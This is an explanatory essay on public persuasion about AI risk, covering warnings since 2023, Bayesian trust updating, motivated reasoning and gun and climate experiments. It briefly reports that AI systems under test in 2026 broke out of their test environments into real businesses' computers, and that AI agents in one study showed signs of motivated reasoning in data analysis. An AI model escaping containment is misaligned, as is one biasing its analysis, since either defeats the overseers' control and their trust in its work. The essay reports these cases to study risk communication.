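# Why It Is Hard to Persuade the Public About AI Risk: Prior Belief, Motivated Reasoning and Perceived Alarmism

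## What it means to persuade someone of a technology risk

Risk perception is people's judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is. It often differs from what specialists calculate. Researchers began to study it because, from the 1960s on, much of the public disagreed with the engineers and officials who thought nuclear power was safe. These engineers and officials assumed that people lacked information and would be less afraid if they were given the facts. Researchers later named this assumption the deficit model, and many studies have since found evidence against it.

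With artificial intelligence (AI), the roles are partly reversed, since many specialists are trying to make the public more worried. Some warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others put immediate harms first, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. By late 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Whether that counts as a success for the people giving the warnings depends on what they wanted to change.

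### Belief, ranking, policy support and action

A warning can change whether someone believes a risk is real. It can also change how high they rank it among their concerns (its salience), whether they support a policy to reduce it, and whether they act themselves, such as by writing to a legislator or joining a protest.

A bus driver in Ohio might tell a pollster that she supposes AI could wipe out humanity. Asked which problems worry her most, she might name rent and her mother's care without mentioning AI. She might also want the government to test powerful AI systems before companies release them, but have done nothing about it, and nobody has asked her to. These answers are consistent with each other, and a campaigner could count her as either persuaded or unpersuaded.

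The blogger Scott Alexander describes this gap, and admits to it, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a book that predicts human extinction from AI. He lists other alarms that would change everything if they were true, from falling sperm counts to dying insects, and observes that most people cannot settle such questions, so they set them aside and wait for firmer evidence. He suspects they do this partly because the conclusion would be inconvenient, which is motivated reasoning. But he also defends the habit, arguing that without it societies would have completely disrupted themselves dozens of times for disasters that never came.

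*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that about 72% of people in the United States and 85% worldwide believe that climate change is happening, but that many of them do not act. Some researchers therefore measure belief, policy support and action separately. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes an experiment with 51,224 people in 60 countries. Most of them read or did something meant to influence their views or behavior on climate change, while a comparison group read a literary passage. To measure belief, the researchers asked how far participants agreed, from 0 to 100, with four statements, such as that climate change seriously threatens humanity. To measure policy support, they asked about nine measures, such as higher carbon taxes. To measure action, they offered an optional, tiring number-checking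 task that participants could do to have trees planted.

A message can affect belief, policy support and action differently, so measuring one of them doesn't show how the message affected the others. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports on three climate messages about what other people think and do. None of them raised belief, but one that described a norm as changing raised support for climate policies, and another that invited people to work together reduced tree planting.

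On AI, action seems to lag furthest behind. Holly Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced systems. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Elmore says the group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

### Public warnings about AI since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, was the first of the recent warnings to gather a large number of signatures, and 31,810 people have signed it. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and automated jobs to "loss of control of our civilization".

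Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced that leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that the statement was short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open the discussion.

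In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with anything like present techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly backs it.

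In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies called for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the support from people still employed at Anthropic was new. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction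 warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

By 10 September, one of Coxon's posts had 24.1 million views, as shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) that public attention to AI risk had surged. View counts measure that attention, but they don't measure how many readers believed the post, or how many of those who did still worried less about AI than about paying the rent.

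### How one warning differs from another

A severe warning stresses catastrophe or extinction, and critics call such warnings hyperbolic. A moderate warning stresses limited harms or uses measured language. These definitions overlap because a speaker can choose the harm, the probability assigned to it and the tone separately. For example, a warning about extinction in measured language fits both definitions.

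| Warning | Harm named | Probability claimed | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | No figure | Urgent, with a run of rhetorical questions |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | No figure | Dry |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Death of everyone | Near certainty, on present methods | Blunt |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | Above 10% within a decade | Emphatic |
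| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | Measured |

Christiano's warning names a severe harm in moderate language. Suppose an experimenter compares a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a calm article about biased hiring software and finds that readers trust the article more. The extinction claim, the near certainty or the bluntness may have put them off. The experimenter cannot tell which, because the texts differ in all three, as they do in many studies of severe and moderate messages. To separate the effects, a researcher would need eight texts (2 × 2 × 2), combining a high and a low version of each.

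For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, whether they were about extinction or immediate harms. They therefore compared the effects of naming different harms, but did not test the effect of a more alarmist tone.

A reader's response also depends on prior belief, which is how likely they thought a claim was before they met the new message. Someone who already put the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten learns little from Hubinger's figure, while someone who put it at one in a million may decide that Hubinger is exaggerating. That second reaction is perceived alarmism, the audience's judgement that a speaker overstates a danger, whether or not the judgement is correct.

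Source credibility is how expert and how honest an audience takes a speaker to be, and with AI the two conflict. The people who build unreleased systems know them best, but they also have something to sell. VandeHei and Allen report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of playing up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Coxon made the opposite complaint, that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private.

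Framing means presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out. In 2026, AI systems being tested at more than one company broke out of their test environments and into the computers of real businesses. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, cited these break-ins in arguing that developers have no reliable way to align their systems. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* took the recorded incidents as a reason for tighter oversight but saw no need for panic. Both accounts are warnings, but they could leave a reader with quite different ideas of what to fear.

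People who want the public to take AI risk seriously disagree about which sort of message works. According to Alexander's review, those who favour gradual measures think a cautious manner keeps academics, companies and governments listening. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staff think the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to somebody who states the case without hedging. Alexander notes that each camp says what it honestly believes and also thinks its own message is better publicity.

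### What experiments, polls and before-and-after surveys can show

Evidence on that dispute comes mostly from randomised survey experiments, such as Hoes and Gilardi's. In three rounds between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. Random assignment made the groups similar on average in everything that might affect their answers, including prior beliefs, so the headlines caused any difference larger than chance would explain. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

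After the first round, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that their question about capability combined two judgments, so they then asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones and about equal in impact. So a person can believe that a catastrophe would be terrible while doubting that it will happen. The researchers also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action than what most survey experiments measure.

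Such an experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts. Participants read a few headlines once, hear no counterarguments, and answer soon afterwards. The quarter-point effect may disappear within a week, or it may grow if people hear the same message every day from different sources. Prolific's users are also not a cross-section of the public, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples only for ideology and gender.

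An opinion poll is better than the experiment at estimating how many people hold a view at a given moment, because pollsters try to question a sample that resembles the whole population. They cannot tell from this estimate why people hold the view or what would change it. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The bus driver in Ohio could be one of them. If the pollster had instead asked her only to name the country's biggest problems, which measures salience, she would not have mentioned AI.

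A before-and-after survey asks the same questions twice, to the same people or to two similar samples, with some event or message in between. It can show that opinion changed, but it is much worse at showing why, because there is usually no comparison group that missed the event. Within a few weeks in September 2026, for example, Coxon resigned, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, OpenAI released its new model GPT-6 Astra, and reporters were still covering the break-ins. If Americans were more worried in October than in August, any or all of these could be the reason. Interviewing the same people twice adds another problem, since the first interview may itself prompt them to think about the subject.

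In any study design, researchers have many chances to pick the analysis that favors their theory. Preregistration is meant to limit this. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* defines it as fixing the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan publicly before seeing any results, and then reporting every planned analysis.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Across 69 tests, that standard would produce three or four false findings on average even if the headlines had no effect, so they also calculated stricter figures that correct for the number of tests. In the second round, the extinction headlines appeared to lower the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result easily passed the 5% test before the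 correction but narrowly missed it afterward, at 5.1%. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest round. A researcher who had not preregistered and had run only the second round could have reported that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms.

However, a plan does not guarantee good work. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a check of 16 preregistered papers in the journal *Psychological Science*, which found that the papers often departed from their plans. Some departures improve a study, such as dropping a statistical method that turns out not to fit the data. A researcher who sticks to a faulty plan can reach an invalid conclusion.

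## Theories of how people take in a warning

When a warning persuades one person and not another, researchers usually offer one of two explanations. One is that both people are trying to get the answer right but have different prior beliefs or different opinions of the speaker. The other is that one of them wants the warning to be false, and that wish has affected their reasoning. The difference matters to campaigners because someone who sincerely doubts the speaker may listen to a different one, or to evidence they can check for themselves, while someone protecting a comfortable belief may find fault with that evidence too.

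### Bayes' rule and the doubtful messenger

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that gives the right size for a change of mind. It is easiest to state in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A smoke alarm that sounds in 90% of fires and on 1% of ordinary evenings has a ratio of 90, so its owner should take it seriously. An alarm that sounds on 90% of evenings, whether or not there is a fire, has a ratio of 1, so its owner learns nothing from it about whether there is a fire.

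People who hear a warning about a new technology often don't know whether its source is careful or alarmist. Suppose a stranger publishes a severe warning about AI, and readers think the two are equally likely. A careful source gives a severe warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is high and 0.1 if it is low. An alarmist gives one with probability 0.9 either way. A sceptical reader puts the chance of high danger at 5%, and an undecided reader puts it at 50%. The table shows how many warnings each reader would expect in 10,000 such cases.

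| | Sceptic (starts at 5%) | Undecided reader (starts at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful source, high danger | 250 × 0.8 = 200 | 2,500 × 0.8 = 2,000 |
| Careful source, low danger | 4,750 × 0.1 = 475 | 2,500 × 0.1 = 250 |
| Alarmist source, high danger | 250 × 0.9 = 225 | 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250 |
| Alarmist source, low danger | 4,750 × 0.9 = 4,275 | 2,500 × 0.9 = 2,250 |
| All warnings | 5,175 | 6,750 |
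| Chance of high danger after a warning | 425 ÷ 5,175 ≈ 8% | 4,250 ÷ 6,750 ≈ 63% |
| Chance that the source is careful | 675 ÷ 5,175 ≈ 13% | 2,250 ÷ 6,750 ≈ 33% |

The sceptic's belief in high danger rises from 5% to about 8%, while their trust that the source is careful falls from 50% to about 13%. The undecided reader's belief rises from 50% to about 63%, and their trust falls only to about 33%. A person who thinks a danger is unlikely has good reason to distrust a source that warns of it loudly. Neither reader made a mistake or wanted a particular answer, so perceived alarmism can arise without any bias.

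The warning carries equal weight with both readers because it multiplies each one's odds by 1.7. The gap between them still widens from 45 percentage points to about 55, so a researcher looking only at the percentages might conclude that the sceptic had resisted the message. The loss of trust matters more when the stranger later warns of an unrelated danger. A severe warning would then multiply the sceptic's odds by only about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the undecided reader.

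Repetition does little to help. If the stranger reassesses AI and gives a second severe warning, the sceptic's belief rises only to 8.5% and trust drops to 5%. A warning from a second stranger, no better known than the first, would raise the sceptic's belief to 13%, and one from a third would raise it to 21%. Additional strangers have this effect only if they reached their views independently. A reader who thinks that AI researchers all get their fears from each other will give a thousand signatures little more weight than one.

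Noor and Yang (2026) work out the general case in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. Their listener gives some weight to the source's own account of its reliability and the rest to an alternative account, then shifts weight towards whichever account made the message more likely. The final belief is a weighted average of what the listener would believe under each account. In the example, a sceptic who was sure that the source was careful would go to 30%, and one who was sure it was alarmist would stay at 5%. A sceptic who gave 13% weight to the source being careful and 87% to it being alarmist would end up at 8%.

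Noor and Yang also show that such a listener can follow Bayes' rule and still look stubborn, in a way psychologists would call confirmation bias. Suppose a student doubts that an advisor judges research as well as the advisor claims. If the student is confident that the research is strong, criticism makes the advisor look like a poor judge, so the student discounts it. A student who is sure that the research is weak discounts praise for the same reason. When the advisor is as accurate as claimed, students at both extremes become, on average, more certain of what they already thought.

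### Whether people do lower their trust

Real people do something like this, although the evidence is mixed on the part that matters most for warnings. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 people rated how reliable a speaker seemed, from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by that speaker. In one scenario, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended a remedy for a severe cough. He suggested either plenty of fluids, which was the expected advice, or valium, which was unexpected. Across the study, unexpected claims lowered the ratings by 1.1 points on average, while expected claims raised them by about half a point.

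When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims again raised trust. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. In a third experiment, the researchers did not mention reliability to the 416 participants, who read one claim and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same speaker. They rated the second claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first had been expected than when it had been surprising. So a surprising claim seems to make a speaker somewhat less credible on the next subject, as we would expect from the arithmetic, even when people have no proof that the claim is false.

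Collins and colleagues also found a small backfire effect, in which hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker made people believe it less than before. This too can follow from Bayes' rule if the listener thinks the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false, as people think of some used-car dealers. Most critics of AI companies express a weaker suspicion than this. If a company would give the same warnings however great the danger, to raise its valuation, those warnings carry no information and should not change a listener's beliefs. They should reduce worry only if the company is more likely to give them when the danger is low.

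Adjusting their trust in a source does not guarantee that people end up closer to the truth. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome in time to use the result, so listeners have to judge the forecaster by what they already believe. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated groups of 50 agents who received evidence, talked to their neighbours and revised their trust in this way. The groups approached the truth quickly at first. But some split into camps with stable, opposed beliefs, even though the agents had no motives, because agents came to treat evidence against their view as a sign that the source was unreliable. In earlier simulations of isolated agents, those who revised their trust often did slightly worse than those who left it fixed, though they did better if they began with some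 relevant knowledge.

### Motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed research on how people's motives affect their thinking and divided those motives into accuracy goals and directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer.

Accuracy goals generally make people think harder. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, and in other studies people with accuracy goals relied less on ethnic stereotypes. Telling participants that they would have to justify their judgements made no difference if they had already seen the information. Thinking harder did not always help. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

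Kunda argues that people with directional goals, who want to reach a particular conclusion, cannot simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. The bias comes from how they search for evidence. A programmer with a new mortgage, reading that AI may soon be beyond human control, might think at once of the millennium bug and several other technology scares that came to nothing, but might not think of asbestos or leaded petrol. Everything the programmer remembers is true, so the reasoning feels objective.

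People can also apply stricter standards to unwelcome evidence. Kunda describes a study she ran with Sherman in which participants read a detailed report that caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell the stronger parts of the research from the weaker ones.

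Prior belief could explain results like these just as well. Smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, but perhaps they had always thought smoking was fairly safe, which would also explain why they smoked. Kunda tried to rule out this explanation in another caffeine study. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. Men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand but had nothing to lose if the article was right. The assumption that their beliefs were the same is the weak point, because women who drank a lot of coffee might have paid more attention to earlier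 claims about women's health and already found reasons to doubt them.

It is harder to say what motivated reasoning predicts about AI. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so the wish to survive cannot by itself explain why some people accept the warning and others reject it. The explanation needs a motive that varies between people. For example, people who work for an AI company or have a pension invested in one may be inclined to doubt the warning, while people who have long disliked technology firms may be inclined to believe it.

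### Cultural cognition

Wanting to belong to a group is another such motive. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people notice dangers when doing so supports their preferred way of life, and overlook other dangers. Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people think society should put the collective before the individual, and "grid" is how far they think it should be organized by ranks and fixed roles.

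Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues turned this into the hypothesis of cultural cognition, which they could test with surveys and experiments. People with individualistic values tend to admire commerce and industry, so they are inclined to doubt that these cause serious environmental harm. People with egalitarian values already suspect industry of creating inequality and readily believe that it is also dangerous. On this view, the directional goal is to stay in good standing with people who matter to you. One voter's opinion of nuclear power has no effect on any reactor, but it can cause friction with friends or family who disagree.

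Kahan and his colleagues have tested the idea on guns, climate change and nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about. Given the same information about nanotechnology, people whose values made them doubt environmental risks concluded that its benefits outweighed its dangers, while people with the opposite values concluded the reverse. Participants also gave more credit to experts who seemed to share their values, whatever those experts said. People's values may therefore predispose them to disagree about a new technology before most of them have an opinion of it.

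AI warnings don't fit the pattern neatly. The people who give them call for limits on industry, which should appeal to egalitarians, but many of them run or work for AI companies. More generally, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg and the economists Gertrud Fremling and John Lott argued that cultural values account for only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risk. Douglas herself objected that Kahan's group had modelled its idea of values too closely on American political disputes.

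### Telling bias from prior belief

Trusting experts who share your values might be motivated reasoning, or it might be a sensible rule for someone who thinks people with those values are usually right. Most of the evidence in this field is ambiguous in the same way, and the worked example shows why.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a term to Bayes' rule to model motivated reasoning. A motivated person multiplies prior belief by the evidence, as a Bayesian would, and then by a factor that favours the attractive answer. Suppose the sceptic from the example strongly wants the danger to be low, and this wish multiplies the odds of high danger by 0.59. The warning multiplies them by 1.7, so the two effects cancel out and the sceptic stays at 5%. Another reader also starts at 5% and has no such wish, but is certain that the source is an alarmist. Their likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷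 0.9, or 1, so they stay at 5% as well. An experimenter who measures only belief before and after the warning cannot tell these two people apart.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* extends the point to a common model of people who care about both accuracy and a preferred conclusion. In that model, every person with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person without the motive who would hold identical beliefs after any message. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same article therefore cannot show which of them, if either, is biased. Asking participants how much they trust the source doesn't solve the problem, because a directional motive can act by lowering that trust. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand likewise argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual study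 designs often cannot support the causal claims researchers make from them.

A better experiment changes the motive while holding the information and prior beliefs fixed. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now accept this requirement, but that nobody has yet met it cleanly. Two recent designs work around the difficulty.

Thaler solved this problem by using messages that should not change a Bayesian's trust in their source. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on divisive topics such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. It came either from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because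 they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message should have affected their trust. Yet they thought that a message favouring their party's view was 9 percentage points more likely to be from the accurate source than one against it. The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. Surprise, the sceptic's reason for distrusting the alarming stranger, cannot explain this result, because neither message was more surprising than the other.

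Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more natural information and varied its order. The order of the same facts should not change a Bayesian's conclusion, but it might change a motivated person's, since learning early which answer is welcome could bias how they read the rest. In the first study, participants read about real ballot proposals. Some learned which party's politicians backed a proposal before reading the reasons for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. Support from their own party influenced how they meant to vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but the order made no difference.

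In the second study, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposal. Some participants learned their side only after reading the information. In this group, those who had to defend the proposal were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to attack it. The gap was nearly 12 points among participants who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than party loyalty, and that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. By that reasoning, there is more cause to suspect motivated reasoning in people who debate AI risk for a living, on either side, than in people who have never had to defend a position on it.

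The two papers disagree about whether party loyalty biases people who are only reading, possibly because Thaler asked about issues the parties had fought over for years, while Little and Nunnari chose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties. AI in late 2026 may be more like the proposals Little and Nunnari chose.

Researchers can also look for bias in how someone searches for an answer, instead of in the conclusion they reach. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, did this with AI agents, whose every step a computer can record. The agents analysed identical medical data in which the suspected cause of a cancer was labelled as a vaccine, an unnamed exposure or alcohol. They were most likely to find harm when the label was alcohol, which could simply reflect prior belief. Some agents also searched longer or chose different methods when the label changed,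 which Yang treats as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. This evidence was clearest in the medical task and weaker in tasks about elections and war. The method is harder to use on people because they leave much less detailed records.

*Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs Bayes' rule required. More analytic thinkers came closer to the rule. There was little evidence that their skill magnified any political bias, as it might if they used it to invent objections to conclusions they disliked.

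Thaler's method would transfer easily to AI. A researcher could ask people what percentage of AI scientists put the chance of extinction above 10%, tell them that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess, and see whether those with money in technology stocks trust "lower" more readily. This would show whether they wanted the danger to be small, which a researcher couldn't tell from their opinion of a book about extinction.

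### Barriers proposed for extinction messages

Some researchers think talk of extinction faces obstacles beyond distrust and ordinary motives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) try to explain why three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. They propose that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Around 60% of people in various polls were already worried about losing control of AI, but they ranked it below war, unemployment and other problems, and hardly anyone searched the web for "AI extinction". An explanation therefore has to account mostly for low salience and inaction, and only partly for disbelief.

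The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986. According to the theory, reminders of mortality produce deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. In a 1994 experiment, American students wrote about their own death or a neutral subject, then judged one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer who praised their country. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will trigger such defences and that most of the public will dismiss it.

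The evidence for terror management theory is weaker than their account suggests. Many Labs 4, a project in which several laboratories ran the same study, repeated the 1994 experiment and could not reproduce the result, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. Even if the original effect is real, it concerns how people judge a critic of their country, which is very different from whether they believe a forecast. Also, according to the theory, frightened people cling to the worldview they already have, and the worldview of someone who has always distrusted large technology companies supports the warning.

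Trippenbach and colleagues themselves raise the counterexample of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They answer that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so the subject was not remote from their experience. This may well be right, but it relies entirely on their argument about personal experience. The film held its audience, which counts against the idea that people turn away from the subject of mass death itself.

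Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. If some ability of AI systems doubled every four months, it would be 8 times as great after one year and 512 times as great after three. Someone who expected each year to add as much as the first would guess 22 times. Trippenbach and colleagues think the bias makes scenarios of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic, and they cite experiments from 1975 to 2021 that found it even among highly educated people who knew about it. But a reader who does the calculation correctly may still doubt that the doubling will continue, which is a disagreement about evidence. The bias also does not apply to a warning that gives no timetable, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

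Their third barrier draws on the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody can connect a machine takeover with anything they have lived through. Films such as *The Terminator* supply images, but they also make the danger look like fiction. The self-reference effect fits the low salience of AI better than the other two barriers do, since a parent can easily picture a child growing attached to a chatbot. The original experiments measured memory, so they don't show that people disbelieve a risk they cannot picture or refuse to support a law against it.

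All three barriers come from research in other fields. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI and found that the extinction theme performed worst, but comparing themes cannot establish which barrier was responsible, or whether people just found extinction unlikely. The barriers also cannot be absolute, because Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised belief in the danger. To test one of the barriers, a researcher would have to measure it in each person, for instance by checking whether those who do worst on problems about doubling are also the most doubtful about fast AI progress.

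Another proposed barrier is belief in a just world, an idea that the psychologist Melvin Lerner developed from the 1960s onwards. Many people want to think that life is broadly fair and that people get what they deserve. A disaster that kills everyone, infants included, contradicts this belief, and people can keep the belief by deciding that the disaster will not happen. The theory therefore predicts that severe warnings should put off those who hold the belief most strongly. This prediction is more specific than those of the other theories, because people differ in how strongly they hold the belief and a questionnaire can measure the difference. Researchers have tested it with warnings about climate change.

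## Experiments on guns and climate: do people resist evidence they dislike?

Much of the research on how people treat unwelcome evidence concerns gun control and climate change. Americans have argued about both for decades, so experimenters can easily find people who will dislike a given fact about either. Experiments have shown many times that some of these people find fault with the evidence. Some also misread it, although the best-known claim about who is most prone to misreading has held up badly. Experiments hardly ever find the backfire effect, in which people come away more convinced of the opposite.

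### Judging arguments

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two laboratory studies of students from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University, with 126 students in the first and 136 in the second. Each student gave opinions on gun control or on affirmative action (policies that favour groups who have suffered discrimination, for example in hiring), then rated eight arguments on that subject, four for and four against, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from political parties and campaign groups, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun control. Taber and Lodge edited them to be similar in length and difficulty. They repeatedly asked the students to be objective and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

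The students still rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. The bias was clearest among those with the strongest opinions and those who knew the most about politics. Students with weak opinions mostly showed little or no bias, although in the first study they too were biased about gun control.

A computer timed the students' reading without their knowledge. On average they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with strong opinions or a lot of political knowledge spent four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer. In the second study, students also listed their thoughts about some of the arguments. They had more to say about the ones they disagreed with, and almost all of it was critical.

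In another task, the students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only who had made each one. The most knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, chose on average six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Taber and Lodge asked for the students' opinions again. Students with strong opinions or a lot of knowledge had generally become more extreme, even though the available arguments were balanced. The most knowledgeable third were 27% more extreme about affirmative action after rating the arguments. This was the most surprising result, because most earlier attempts to measure such a shift directly had failed. A famous 1979 experiment on the death penalty had only asked people whether they felt their views had hardened.

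This result is also the least secure, because it comes from groups of about 40 students and some of the shifts met only a lenient statistical threshold, which chance alone would meet 10% of the time. Every student read arguments, so there was no comparison group of people who gave their opinion twice without reading any. Thinking about gun control for an hour might make anyone's view firmer, whatever they read.

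Taber and Lodge concede that some of what they call bias may be reasonable. Someone who has thought about guns for years, and knows that campaigners choose facts that suit their case, has reason to trust their own conclusion over one paragraph from the NRA. Taber and Lodge think scepticism has become bias when people avoid the other side's arguments, or when two groups disagree more after reading the same material.

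### A skin cream and a gun ban

People can reasonably disagree about how strong an argument is, so a table of figures with a single correct reading gives a cleaner test of whether they resist evidence they dislike. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults such a table in spring 2013. They used nine questions to measure each person's numeracy, meaning skill and care in using numbers.

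Participants read about an imaginary study and chose which of two conclusions its figures supported. For some, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes. For others, it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The figures were identical:

| | Rash got worse (or crime rose) | Rash got better (or crime fell) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream (or banned handguns) | 223 | 75 |
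| Did not use it (or had no ban) | 107 | 21 |

To tell whether the cream helped, the reader has to compare how often rashes got worse in each group. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75%) got worse, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who didn't use it, so people who used the cream did better. Most people look first at the 223, which is about three times the 75 beside it, so the cream seems to make rashes worse. But most rashes also got worse without the cream. Comparing the 223 with the 107 below it gives the wrong answer too, because more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

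Kahan and colleagues chose the figures so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer became that the cream did harm or that the ban was associated with rising crime.

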